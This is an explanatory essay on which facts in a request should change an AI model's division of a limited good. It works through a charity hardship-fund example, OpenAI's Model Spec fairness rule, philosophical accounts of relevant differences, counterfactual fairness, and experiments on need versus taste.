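# When an AI's Distributive Choices Should Change with Who Is Asking and Why

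## What a distributive choice is and what can change it

A distributive choice is a decision, ranking or recommendation that settles who gets how much of a limited good or burden. Examples include dividing an inheritance, ordering a waiting list for flats, and working out what each of three flatmates owes for a broken boiler. Philosophers study the principles behind such choices under the heading of distributive justice, and economists study how people make them by having volunteers divide real money in the laboratory. People now also put these choices to large language models, the AI systems that produce text in reply to a written request (the prompt). This raises the partly moral, partly technical question of which facts in a request should change the model's answer and which should not.

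### One fund, four changes

Suppose a tenants' charity has 1,200 dollars left in its hardship fund this month and two applicants, Ana and Ben. They earn about the same, both have lost hours at work, and each wants help with about 1,200 dollars of bills. A caseworker pastes both applications into a language model, Ana's first, and asks how to divide the money. Since nothing sets the two apart, the obvious answer is 600 dollars each.

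Now change one fact at a time, returning to the original case after each change.

If Ana's landlord will evict her on Friday unless she pays 900 dollars of back rent, that is a reason to give her more, and 900 dollars for Ana and 300 for Ben begins to look sensible. If the only change is that Ben's application comes first in the prompt, the split should still be 600 each, because nothing about either person's life has changed.

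Next, the caseworker discovers that the money is a prize, which the charity awards every year to the volunteer who recruits the most new members. Ben recruited forty and Ana twelve, so Ben should have all of it. If Ana also faces eviction, that fact, which earlier changed the division by 300 dollars, now changes it little or not at all, because the charity promised this money for something else. Whether a fact is relevant therefore depends on the rest of the case, and a fixed list of relevant facts would give the wrong division for either the fund or the prize.

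Last, suppose Ben typed the request himself. Neither his bills nor Ana's have changed, and asking doesn't strengthen his claim to the money. But unlike the change of order, this change affects what the model should believe, because it now has only Ben's word for Ana's situation and might reasonably ask for her side. It may also affect what kind of help the model owes Ben.

Ana and Ben are the claimants, the people who stand to receive a share. The asker is the person or organisation that makes the request to the model. In the original case this is the caseworker, and in the last one it is Ben. Need is how badly a person lacks something required for health, safety or a decent life, so Ana's eviction bears on need. Desert is what a person merits because of effort, contribution or conduct, so Ben's forty recruits bear on desert.

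Some other terms concern the prompt. A template is the fixed wording and layout into which someone inserts the facts of a case, such as a form with "Applicant 1" printed above "Applicant 2". A persona is a character or role that the prompt assigns the model, such as a veteran auditor or a kindly grandmother. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The charity might write one to describe the fund so that its caseworkers don't each have to.

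OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, divides that last category more finely. "System" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages from whoever builds the application, and "user" messages from the person using it, although developers may also put plain data in user messages. OpenAI acknowledges that in applications built on its models, the assistant cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer, so it must sometimes guess who is asking. By default, the Spec gives quoted text no authority, so if Ben's application letter includes an order to award him everything, the model does not have to follow it.

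### Dividing money in the laboratory

Most comparisons between models and people come from two kinds of experiment. In one, the dictator game, the experimenter gives one player a sum of money, and that player alone decides how much to pass to a second player. The first player keeps the rest, so the split reflects both their view of fairness and their self-interest.

In a spectator experiment, an uninvolved person divides money between two others, often after those two have done a paid task. No division costs the spectator anything, so the choice is better evidence of what the spectator thinks is fair. The experimenter can also vary one fact, such as who worked harder or who got lucky, and see whether the split changes.

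A model that divides the hardship fund for a caseworker is in roughly the spectator's position. When researchers instead cast a model as the dictator, its choices are harder to interpret, because it has no money of its own to give up and a generous split may show only what it has learned about how people describe generosity. If Ben is the asker, the model still gains nothing, but it is helping someone who gains from every dollar it moves to him.

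### Invariance, sensitivity and two ways to go wrong

A case x is everything in the prompt: the facts about the claimants, the purpose of the money, the asker, the order, the template, and any persona or system prompt. The share of the money that the model gives Ana in case x is y(x), which runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 in the even split. The case x′ is the same as x except for one feature, and two prompts that differ in this way are called a minimal pair.

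- Invariance: if the changed feature is irrelevant, then y(x′) = y(x).
- Sensitivity: if the changed feature is relevant and favours Ana, then y(x′) > y(x); if it favours Ben, then y(x′) < y(x). The change should also be of a fitting size.

Whoever runs the comparison has to state the expected direction of change before looking at the answers, since otherwise any change could count as success. It is harder to say how large the change should be. A model that gives Ana 610 dollars instead of 600 when she faces eviction has moved in the right direction but left her 290 dollars short of the rent. Few moral views give an exact figure here, and usually the best anyone can defend is a range.

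In these definitions, y is always Ana's share, wherever her application appears on the page. If a model gives 700 dollars to whichever applicant comes first, y is about 0.58 when Ana comes first and about 0.42 when Ben does, so the model fails invariance. The strict inequality has to allow equality at the ends of the range, because no further bad news can raise Ana's share once she has everything. For an indivisible good, such as a single flat, y can stand for Ana's chance of getting it. Since a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, one answer of 600 and another of 650 show very little, and the fair comparison is between averages over many runs, which scoring formulas build on.

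Invariance can sometimes determine the answer. In the original case, Ana and Ben have the same facts. Assume that names and order are both irrelevant and that the model hands out the whole fund. Let x′ be the prompt with the two names exchanged throughout. The applicant who used to be Ana is now Ben and must get the same as before, so 1 − y(x′) = y(x). Because the applications are otherwise alike, x′ is also the original prompt with the applications in the other order, so y(x′) = y(x). It follows that y(x) = 1/2. This derivation of the even split relies on ignoring names and order and needs no theory of justice. If the claimants differ in a relevant fact, the derivation fails and an even split needs a separate argument.

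A model can therefore err by responding to irrelevant facts or by ignoring relevant ones. The table shows how many dollars Ana gets from each of three invented models. The $900 in the last column is one of several defensible figures.

| Case | Always splits equally | Responds to everything | Makes neither error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Ana's application first | 600 | 700 | 600 |
| Ana faces eviction | 600 | 1,000 | 900 |
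| Ben's application first | 600 | 500 | 600 |
| The money is a prize and Ben won it | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben is the asker | 600 | 550 | 600 |

The equal splitter never makes the first error, because its y(x) is 0.5 for every x, so y(x′) = y(x) whatever has changed. For the same reason, it makes the second error every time something relevant changes. Sensitivity requires y to rise above 0.5 when Ana faces eviction, for example, but this model's y stays at 0.5. A tester who only swapped names and reordered applications would find no errors in it. If the tester instead only added evictions and prizes, and checked only the direction of the change, the middle model would pass, even though it gives more money to whoever is listed first and gives Ana 150 dollars less because Ben typed the request.

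Equal splitting is easy to understand, gives claimants nothing to gain by exaggerating their hardship, and seems neutral. OpenAI also asks its models to be neutral on moral questions by default, setting out the relevant context and differing perspectives without taking a stance. That works well enough for a question about tax policy, but the caseworker needs a number, and 600 dollars is as much a stance as 900 because it gives the threat of eviction no weight. Doubt about the facts is a better defence of the even split. If the model has good reason to disbelieve the story about the landlord, it is back in something like the original case. But this defence holds only when the doubt is real, and a model that always splits equally gives 600 dollars even when there is none.

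### OpenAI's fairness rule

Under the heading "Uphold fairness", OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27, 2025 directs the assistant to be fair "by considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details", which requires sensitivity to the first and invariance to the second.

OpenAI gives the rule "root" authority, the highest of its five levels, so neither developers nor users may override it. If the charity's system prompt told the model to favour men, the model should disregard that line. The system prompt could still explain that the fund exists to prevent evictions, because that doesn't override the rule. It gives the model relevant context, which the rule requires it to consider.

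Under the rest of OpenAI's rule, an assistant helping someone make a decision should not show preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless law or context requires it. OpenAI's example of an exception is a service with an age limit. The assistant should also apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations. The same standard can still produce different results when the facts change. For example, "meet the most urgent need first" can give Ana 600 dollars in the original case and 900 after the landlord's threat.

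OpenAI illustrates the rule with a proof of the Pythagorean theorem. A user asks for a score from 1 to 5 and gives the student's name as Mike, and the assistant awards a 5. The user then submits the same proof under the name Maria. A score of 4.5 would now violate the rule, because only the name has changed. This example tests only whether the score stays the same when the name changes, so a grader that gave every proof a 5, including the wrong ones, would pass. OpenAI gives no example under this rule in which the proof gets worse and the score should drop. In the rule's other example, a user asks for average SAT scores by ethnicity and parental education, and the assistant should supply the figures instead of refusing, so the assistant can discuss a trait that it must leave out of a decision.

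OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since then. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the entries for the December 2025 and August 2026 versions list no change to the fairness rule. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the revision of October 29, 2026 reorganised the guidance around five values, so that models can exercise judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the five is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That seems to apply to a claimant such as Ana, who never writes to the model. The same revision added a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's reading of what people intend and prefer. It helps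 with understanding the asker more than with weighing one claimant against another. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found many passages moved or reworded but the whole similar in philosophy and practice. The sentence about relevant context and irrelevant details is best cited with its 2025 date.

The rule is also a goal, since OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what its models do. When OpenAI tested its models on scenarios drawn from the whole document, compliance ran from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Those figures pool every topic in the Spec, from honesty to tone, so they don't measure fairness separately. OpenAI attributes the shortfall partly to training,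 where a model can produce the right output for an unintended reason and then go wrong in a new situation. This could happen in division problems if, for example, a model learned to treat Mike and Maria alike by no longer reading the proofs closely.

Beyond naming protected traits, OpenAI does not specify which details are relevant and relies on the model's judgement. The example of the student's proof does not help with this, because nobody believes that a student's name bears on whether a proof is valid. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about many of the examples added in October 2026, where so many reasons support the same answer that the examples teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI does not expect greater capability to fill the gap, because it thinks intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs to make. Philosophers have proposed tests of relevance that might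 help. Without one, a model could follow the rule exactly and still not know whether it should matter that Ana fell behind on the rent because she lent the money to her brother.

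## How to tell a relevant difference from an irrelevant one

The usual starting point is the principle that like cases should be treated alike, which goes back to Aristotle. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes a distribution between two people as just when the ratio between their shares equals the ratio between the people. If Ana and Ben are equals dividing 1,200 dollars, each gets 600. If Ana counts for three times as much as Ben, she gets 900 and he gets 300. Aristotle adds that quarrels break out when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. A model makes the first mistake when it favours whoever comes first in the prompt, and it makes the second if it always splits evenly.

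The principle doesn't specify in what respect Ana and Ben must be equal. Aristotle writes that everyone agrees shares should follow desert of some sort, but democrats measure it by free birth, oligarchs by wealth or family, and aristocrats by virtue. (Desert here covers more than effort, contribution or conduct, and another English translation of *Book 5* uses "merit".) Any of them could run the hardship fund and treat like cases alike, even an oligarch who consistently gave more to the tenant with larger savings.

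The law professor Peter Westen concludes that the principle "equals are entitled to equal treatment" is empty. It has no content until some outside value settles which people and which treatments are alike, and once we have that value we no longer need the principle. If a threat of eviction is a reason to give a tenant more, and two tenants both face one, we can work out what to do for each without mentioning equality. Peters, another legal scholar, agrees that the principle is a tautology but identifies a related principle that isn't. On that second principle, the way an official treated one person is itself a reason to treat the next person the same way. Suppose a judge mistakenly gives probation to one of two twins who committed a burglary together. The judge then has some reason to give the other twin probation too, even after realizing that prison was the right sentence. Likewise, a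 model that gave yesterday's applicant 700 dollars by mistake would have some reason to repeat the mistake today. Reasonable people disagree about that, and even those who accept it still need to know which applicants count as being in the same position.

### Could you accept the rule from the other side?

The British philosopher R. M. Hare tried to make consistency a stronger test by adding what a person is willing to want. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argues that moral judgements are universalizable, which means that anyone who judges one case must judge every similar case the same way, no matter who is in it. He argues that they are also prescriptive, which means that anyone who sincerely judges that something ought to happen wants it to happen.

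Hare's main example is a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors jail their debtors. B would like to say, "I ought to have A jailed, because he won't pay." But B is in the same position towards C as A is towards B, so the judgement commits B to wanting C to jail him. B doesn't want that, so he has to give up the judgement. C need not exist, since B only has to imagine the case. The argument uses facts, logic, B's inclinations and enough imagination to picture the reversal, and it can fail if any of them is missing.

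One test of relevance has two stages. The first is to state the rule without proper names. "Give Ben the money" fails, but "give the money to whoever types the request" passes, and so does "give more to whoever is listed first". The second stage is harder to pass, because Ben must be willing to live under the rule when Ana types the request and he never hears about it. Hare imagines a germ that turns white skin black and black skin white. Someone who thinks skin colour justifies oppression would have to agree that an infection could give their former victims the right to oppress them, and hardly anyone would accept that.

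The test is good at exposing features that people cite only because they benefit from them, but it is much less help in choosing between rules that people can sincerely hold from either side. For example, "more for whoever would lose their home" and "more for whoever worked longer hours" can both pass. Hare also admits that the argument fails against a fanatic who is willing to suffer under his own rule, and he relies on such people being rare. A model loses nothing under any rule, so it has to work from the claimants' inclinations and ask whether each could accept the rule from the other's position.

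### What the good is for

In *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962, Bernard Williams (2005) starts from the same thin principle, that every difference in treatment must have some general reason. He points out that someone could satisfy this principle by treating black people differently just because they are black. He therefore adds that the reasons must be relevant and must actually govern what happens.

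Williams argues that the good being distributed determines which differences between people are relevant. Apart from prevention, the right reason for giving someone medical treatment is that they are ill, which Williams regards as a necessary truth. Where treatment costs money, a rich patient and a poor patient with the same illness get different treatment, which Williams calls irrational. An obvious objection is that illness gives both patients a right to treatment, and money is only a means of obtaining it. Williams accepts this distinction but replies that a right only some people can use does not sufficiently control who gets treated.

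Relevant differences are harder to identify for goods that people earn. Williams considers expensive private schools, whose defenders might say that the schools exist to maintain a tradition of leadership and that the children of former pupils are best at maintaining it. On this view, parentage is relevant to admission, and promise alone is not enough. Williams argues that a dispute about who merits a place is also a dispute about what the education is for. He adds that education can rationally serve only a limited range of purposes, which narrows the possible grounds for admission but does not settle which is right.

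Robert Nozick objects in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that an activity's goal need not determine who benefits from it. The goal of barbering is to cut hair, but a barber who took the job because he likes conversation may prefer talkative customers, and a gardener need not start with the lawn in the worst state. Nozick asks why a doctor should be different. Someone might reply that medicine is by definition for the sick, so he invents "schmoctoring", which is exactly like doctoring except that its goal is to earn the practitioner money. He asks why, if doctoring must go to the neediest, schmoctoring need not. Nozick thinks that without the appeal to goals, Williams is left with the claim that society should provide for its members' important needs, and has given no argument for it. He adds that Williams ignores where the goods come from, since they often arrive already attached to people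 who are entitled to decide who gets them and why.

That last point answers the objection for the hardship fund. The donors owned the money, they gave it to relieve hardship, and the charity holds it on those terms. A caseworker who preferred talkative tenants would be spending other people's money against their wishes, which the barber isn't doing. So Nozick's premises support the same allocation as Williams's, though for a different reason. The two views conflict when an owner's purpose has little to do with what the good usually does for people. Suppose a landlord with a spare flat wants a neighbour who plays chess, and asks a model to rank the applicants. On Nozick's view, skill at chess is relevant because the landlord owns the flat. Someone closer to Williams would say that an applicant sleeping in a car has a stronger case than one who plays chess well. Both views are reasonable, and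 a tester should not mark either ranking as an error without saying which view the test assumes.

Ownership also limits the derivation of the even split, which assumed that the recipients' names don't matter. That assumption holds when a charity divides its hardship fund, but it may not hold when Ana's aunt divides her own birthday money between her niece and a stranger.

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that no single principle should govern the distribution of everything, and that the right criterion for each good depends on a society's shared understanding of it. Ronald Dworkin's review in The New York Review of Books lists some of Walzer's examples: medicine and other necessities according to need, punishment and honours according to desert, higher education according to talent, and jobs according to what the employer needs. For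 Walzer, injustice arises when people use their success with one good to get another, as when wealthy people buy honours. A student's grades can therefore be relevant to awarding honours but irrelevant to the student's place in a hospital queue.

Dworkin's main objection to Walzer is that people argue about justice where they have no shared understanding to consult, as Americans do over medical care. A second worry is that a society may share a bad understanding, so a caste system with general support would pass. A simpler difficulty for the hardship fund is that money has no one social meaning, since the same 1,200 dollars can be relief, a prize, wages or a refund. Walzer's approach helps decide who should get a kidney or a medal, but the criterion for cash has to come from the purpose of the particular fund.

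### Claims, shares and lotteries

All these views help to identify what counts, but they say little about how much it should change the division. The philosopher John Broome offers a formula. According to Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their relative strength. A claim, in Broome's sense, is a reason for giving someone a good that we owe to that person. If Ana's claim has strength a and Ben's has strength b, Ana's fair share of the fund is

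y = a / (a + b)

If Ana and Ben have equal claims, Ana's share, y, is 1/2. If her claim is three times as strong as his, y is 3/4, or 900 of the 1,200 dollars. This follows Aristotle's rule that shares should be proportional to desert, but it uses the strength of each person's claim instead of desert.

Many reasons for giving someone a good are not claims. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who will die without it, one of whom is a surgeon who would go on to save other people. Her skill is a reason to treat her, but the hospital doesn't owe it to her to count that skill, so it doesn't strengthen her claim. Giving her the drug could be right and still be unfair to the other patient. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that when you can save either five people or one, the only fair procedure is to toss a coin, but you should save the five anyway because the greater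 good outweighs the unfairness. A difference can therefore be relevant to the decision without being relevant to fairness, so someone who wants a model to be "fair" has to say whether they mean the narrow sense, which counts only claims, or the broad sense, which counts every reason relevant to the decision.

*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly as long as they all get the same amount, however small. In this narrow sense, withholding a good from everyone can be fair. If a model refused to divide the 1,200-dollar fund and the money stayed in the bank, neither Ana nor Ben could complain of being treated worse than the other. But both would still be short of money, which is why claims also have to be met.

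The formula needs adjusting when the good is indivisible. Suppose the charity has one flat, and Ana and Ben have equal claims to it. Most people think it matters whether the charity tosses a coin or picks Ana because the caseworker likes her name, but the choice makes no difference if only total benefit counts. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) argues that a utilitarian approach, which looks only at total benefit, cannot adequately explain when fairness requires random choice. In Broome's view, a lottery gives each person a chance when they cannot all have a share, and the chance stands in for satisfying the claim. For unequal claims, Broome proposes a weighted lottery. If Ana's claim were three times as strong as Ben's, she would get a 3/4 chance.

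The case for a lottery is strongest when claims are equal. When they are unequal, reasonable people disagree, because a weighted draw would sometimes give the flat to the person with the weaker claim. Many would simply give it to Ana. There is also no scale for measuring the 3. If we judge her claim to the money to be twice as strong instead, she gets 800 dollars, 100 short of her rent, and the landlord evicts her anyway. The formula shows who should get more and roughly how much, but someone still has to notice that Ana needs 900 dollars to keep her home.

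If Ana and Ben have equal claims, a model would do better to report this and suggest that the caseworker draw lots than to recommend Ana on half its runs and Ben on the other half. Such variation is not a lottery, because each run confidently gives bad reasons why one person's case is stronger.

### Features that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that no list of relevant differences can be right, such as one saying that need and effort count in favour and names don't count. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason, or the opposite reason, in another. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason for me to return it to you. If I then learn that you stole it from the library, I have no reason to return it to you, even though I still borrowed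 it from you.

In distributive choices, the same fact can count differently depending on what is being given and why. Ben gets the prize because he recruited forty people. If the charity offers a free course to volunteers who struggle with recruiting, those forty recruits are a reason to give the place to Ana. A steady wage counts against an applicant to a hardship fund and in favour of an applicant for a loan. Eviction moved 300 dollars from Ben to Ana when the money was for hardship, but little or nothing when it was a prize.

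Dancy's critics reply that these examples describe the reasons badly. They say the wage matters only as a sign of need to the fund and of ability to repay to the lender, and that need always favors giving and ability to repay always favors lending. Similarly, a borrowed book has to go back to its owner, and the thief isn't the owner. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that even if reasons do depend on context, principles can mention the context, as in "Give more to the tenant facing eviction, if the money is for hardship and the threat is real."

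The objection defeats a list of surface features, but it may not defeat a list with conditions attached. Dancy would say that nobody can finish writing the conditions, since a new case can always add another. A model's developer doesn't have to settle this. Dancy allows that some features count by default, unless something in the case stops them from counting, so a list of defaults is a sensible place to begin. The developer still has to test each feature in more than one context, because a model can learn "eviction means more money" from a hundred hardship cases and then apply it to the prize.

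### Grounds and evidence

The critics' reply depends on the distinction between grounds and evidence, which matters well beyond Dancy. A ground is a feature that gives a reason in itself, while evidence matters only because it makes some ground more or less likely. Ana's rent arrears are a ground for helping her from the hardship fund, but her postcode is at most evidence that she has arrears.

To test whether a feature matters in itself or only as evidence of something else, we can hold that other thing fixed and vary the feature. Suppose 40 in every 100 applicants from Ana's district are behind on their rent, compared with 10 in every 100 from Ben's, and neither form mentions rent. The postcodes then give some reason to think that Ana is worse off. Now suppose both tenants send in rent statements showing that they each owe 200 dollars. If the statements are genuine, the postcodes are no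 further evidence of arrears, and any effect they still have on the split is an error. An address would still matter, however much else the caseworker knew, if the charity had raised the money for people whose homes flooded in one district and gave only to residents.

Williams observes that people who discriminate by colour almost never give colour itself as their reason. They claim that it correlates with something that could be relevant, such as stupidity or irresponsibility. Williams thinks these correlations are mostly rationalizations. Still, when someone defends using a feature that seems irrelevant, we can ask what it is supposed to be evidence of and whether it is good evidence.

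An accurate predictor may still not be a relevant difference. If ethnicity predicted arrears in some city, a model that used it to fill a gap in the form would put some applicants at a disadvantage because of their group's average. Some philosophers hold that acting on a sound statistic wrongs nobody, while others think it fails to treat people as individuals. OpenAI's rule is against using demographic details this way, with exceptions for law and context. In the hardship fund, the model seldom needs to take a side, because it can ask for the rent statement.

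Sometimes a selection criterion is relevant, but people don't have an equal chance of meeting it. Williams imagines a society whose prestigious warrior class used to recruit only from wealthy families. Reformers open it to anyone who passes a test of strength, but nearly all the warriors still come from wealthy families because everyone else is too badly fed to pass. The wealthy say they exclude people for being weak, and warriors do need strength, so the test uses a relevant feature. Yet Williams thinks the poor still lack an equal opportunity, because poverty made them weak and the society could do something about it.

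### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists have tried to build that kind of causal history into a definition. Kusner, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if that person would have received the same decision had their protected trait, such as race or sex, been different. They start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each one affects the others. Write T for the trait, which in Ana's case has the value t, and X for everything else on her form. Her share y is counterfactually fair if, for every other value t′ and every possible share s,

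P(y(T←t) = s | X, T = t) = P(y(T←t′) = s | X, T = t)

Here y(T←t′) is the share Ana would have got if her trait had been t′. To calculate it, we first use what we know about Ana to estimate the background facts that her trait did not cause. We then set the trait to t′ and recompute everything it does cause, including her income or test scores if they depend on it in the model. Finally, we calculate her share from the results.

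This is a bigger change than swapping Mike for Maria on a proof, which leaves the proof as it was. It can also catch problems that a swap would miss. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents, so an insurer charges more for red cars. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers. The insurer never asks about race, so changing only the applicant's race would not change the price. But a careful driver from that group might have bought a blue car and paid less if they had belonged to another group. Leaving race off the form doesn't prevent this, and in this example the insurer can only correct the price by taking race into account.

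Kusner and colleagues also tested the idea on data from American law schools. They predicted first-year results from an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge instead of from test scores and college grades, which their causal model treats as partly caused by race and sex. The predictions were fairer by their definition but somewhat less accurate.

Counterfactual fairness goes wrong when a protected trait has effects that ought to count. Suppose Ana uses a wheelchair, the local buses have no ramps, and she spends 300 dollars a month on taxis that Ben doesn't need. If disability is the protected trait, the definition compares her with an Ana who isn't disabled. That Ana would have no taxi bills, her finances would look like Ben's, and she would get 600 dollars. The real Ana must therefore get 600 too, so a model that satisfied the definition would ignore her taxi costs and any other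 need caused by a disability.

The definition still fails when the cause of a difference is unjust. If a landlord overcharges Ana because of her ethnicity, the extra rent is an effect of her ethnicity, and it has emptied her bank account all the same. Discounting the effects of a disadvantage helps a disadvantaged applicant in law school admissions, but it reduces what she receives from a fund that pays out according to need.

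One repair is to judge the causal routes separately. Silvia Chiappa, in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019), asks whether the decision would have been the same if the trait had differed only along the unfair routes. A standard example is graduate admission to Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Much of the gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. That route from sex to rejection is fair if choosing a department is the applicant's own business, but perhaps not if schools had steered girls away from the less crowded subjects. A diagram of the causal routes shows where the two sides disagree, but it doesn't settle whether the route is fair.

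A caseworker's prompt contains no causal equations, and it is hard to say what Ana's life would have been like if she had been born into another ethnic group. For the hardship fund, a tester can mostly rely on two minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. The split should change when only the costs differ, but not when only the trait differs.

### Sorting a feature

Someone who has to decide whether a feature should change a division can take it through four steps.

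1. State what the good is for and who had the right to decide that. If a gift or a rule leaves the purpose unclear, say which reading you are using.
2. Imagine that every other fact in the case is known for certain. If the feature would still give a reason to divide differently, it is a ground.
3. For a ground, write down whose share it should raise, then look for anything in this case that cancels or reverses it. Ask whether the person who loses by the rule could accept it, and whether you could in their place.
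4. For anything else, ask what ground it is evidence of. If there is none, the split should not change. If there is one, get the fact directly where possible, and check whether law or a rule against discrimination forbids the inference.

A feature is disputed if well-informed people would still disagree at one of these steps. The table applies the procedure to the hardship fund, starting from the original case each time.

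| Changed feature | Sort | What should happen to Ana's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ana faces eviction on Friday | Ground | Rises, ideally to at least the 900 dollars she owes |
| Ana's postcode is poor, and the forms omit rent | Evidence of need | Ask for rent statements; at most a small rise until they arrive |
| Ana's postcode is poor, and both rent statements match | No further evidence of arrears | No change |
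| Ana pays 300 dollars for taxis because of a disability | The cost is a ground | Rises, as it would for any other unavoidable cost of that size |
| Ben's application comes first in the prompt | Irrelevant, unless it records who applied first and the fund works as a queue | No change |
| Ana had a grant last month | Disputed | Falls if the fund should spread its help; otherwise depends on what she still needs |
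| Ben typed the request | Evidence may be one-sided; any duty to favour the asker is disputed | No change on the facts given, but ask for Ana's side |
| Ana lent her rent money to her brother | Disputed | See below |

How to divide the grant is disputed because the word "hardship" doesn't specify the charity's goal. One charity might want to reach as many tenants as it can, and another might prefer to help a few until they are safe. If the system prompt states the goal, that resolves the dispute, and the tester can expect the AI to divide the grant accordingly.

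Ana's rent arrears are a ground for helping her, whatever caused them. Reasonable people disagree about whether a need should count for less when the person brought it on herself, as Ana may have done by lending her brother money. But the loan is also evidence of how large her need is. If her brother is going to repay her on Thursday, she will have the rent before the landlord comes on Friday. The model can ask when he will repay her without deciding whether she should have lent him the money.

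## Need, benefit and taste

Almost nobody would have objected to giving Ana more of the hardship fund when her landlord threatened to evict her. Need is probably the least disputed reason for unequal shares, partly because people with very different views can accept it. Utilitarians expect 900 dollars to do more good for someone about to lose her home than for someone who would buy a better sofa. Egalitarians want to narrow the gap between the two, and people who only want everyone to have enough will start with whoever doesn't. Hare's test also supports giving more to those in need, since it is easy to imagine facing eviction yourself. Even Nozick, who denied that need gives anyone a right to other people's property, did not object to donors choosing to relieve it.

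Need is easy to confuse with capacity to benefit, which is how much better off a given amount of the good would make someone, and with liking, which is how much they enjoy or want it. The three usually go together. For example, a hungry person needs a meal more than a well-fed person does, gains more from it and enjoys it more. But they don't always. Suppose a hospital is short of a painkiller. Clara is in severe pain, which the drug would barely reduce. Dev is in moderate pain, which it would remove completely. Ed is in no pain but likes how the drug feels. Nearly everyone would turn Ed away, but choosing between Clara and Dev is much harder because Clara has the greater need and Dev would benefit more.

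### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

To test whether people treat need differently from liking, an experimenter has to keep the numbers fixed and change only what those numbers measure. Yaari and Bar-Hillel did this in *On Dividing Justly* (1984). Jones and Smith must share a shipment of 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, and they can't trade afterwards. In one version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

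Smith should have all the avocados, since they are useless to Jones. If Jones gets g grapefruit, then

Jones's vitamins = 100g

Smith's vitamins = 50 × 12 + 50 × (12 − g) = 1,200 − 50g

Jones and Smith get equal amounts when Jones receives eight grapefruit (g = 8), which gives each man 800 milligrams, or 1,600 in all. The total is highest when Jones receives every grapefruit, because he gets twice as much from each one as Smith does. Jones then has 1,200 milligrams and Smith has 600, for a total of 1,800. Splitting both fruits in half gives each man 600, which is also equal but wastes six avocados on Jones. Of the 163 people who answered this version, 82% chose to give each man 800 milligrams, and 2% chose the division with the highest total.

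The taste version keeps the same arithmetic but replaces milligrams of vitamins with cents. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The two men are in the same tax bracket, so the difference in what they would pay shouldn't just reflect a difference in wealth. In this version, only 28% of respondents equalised the benefit, and 35%, the largest group, gave Jones every grapefruit.

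Yaari and Bar-Hillel then reduced s, the benefit Smith gets from each piece of fruit, while Jones still got 100 from a grapefruit. For the two to benefit equally, Jones must receive g = 24s / (100 + s) grapefruit, so his share shrinks as s falls. As long as s is below 100, giving Jones all 12 grapefruit produces the highest total benefit. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose each division.

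| What the numbers measure | Smith's figure (s) | Respondents | Equal benefit | Highest total | Even split of both fruits | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | 50 | 163 | 82 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Vitamins | 20 | 146 | 82 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Vitamins | 9.1 | 52 | 38 | 12 | 17 | 33 |
| Tastes | 50 | 122 | 28 | 35 | 9 | 28 |
| Tastes | 20 | 102 | 6 | 47 | 12 | 35 |

When Smith's metabolism worsened from 50 to 20, equal benefit required giving him eight grapefruit instead of four, and just as many respondents supported equal benefit as before. When his liking for fruit fell by the same amount, support for compensating him almost disappeared. The share of respondents who gave Jones at least eight grapefruit also fell, from 87% to 75%, so the results don't show that people wanted to punish Smith for being hard to please.

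The respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980, mostly aged 18 to 23. They answered the question at the end of their entrance examination and had five minutes to pick from a list of divisions, so some may have treated it as a puzzle with a right answer. Lecture audiences, who were not taking an exam, gave similar answers. Each applicant saw only one version, so nobody could notice the change from vitamins to tastes and adjust their answer.

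Yaari and Bar-Hillel compared the answers with nine formal rules from economics and philosophy, including the rule of maximising the total. All nine prescribe the same division for vitamins and for tastes when Smith's figure is 50, because they use only the numbers. A model that extracts and optimises the numbers in a request would therefore miss something most people consider relevant. The two versions are a minimal pair for which the division should change.

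### Needs do not come labelled

Knowing that the numbers measure need isn't always enough either. In another version, Jones needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, and his body can use it only with half as much of a second vitamin, found only in avocados. Smith needs only the second vitamin. Yaari and Bar-Hillel chose the figures so that the possible pairs of benefits are the same as in the original vitamin problem, including 800 for each man and 1,200 for one and 600 for the other. This time 37% of respondents chose equal benefit and 38% chose the highest total. A likely reason is that Smith has no use for grapefruit, so the men compete only for avocados, and the division with the highest total gives them six each. Many respondents may have seen that as the equal split.

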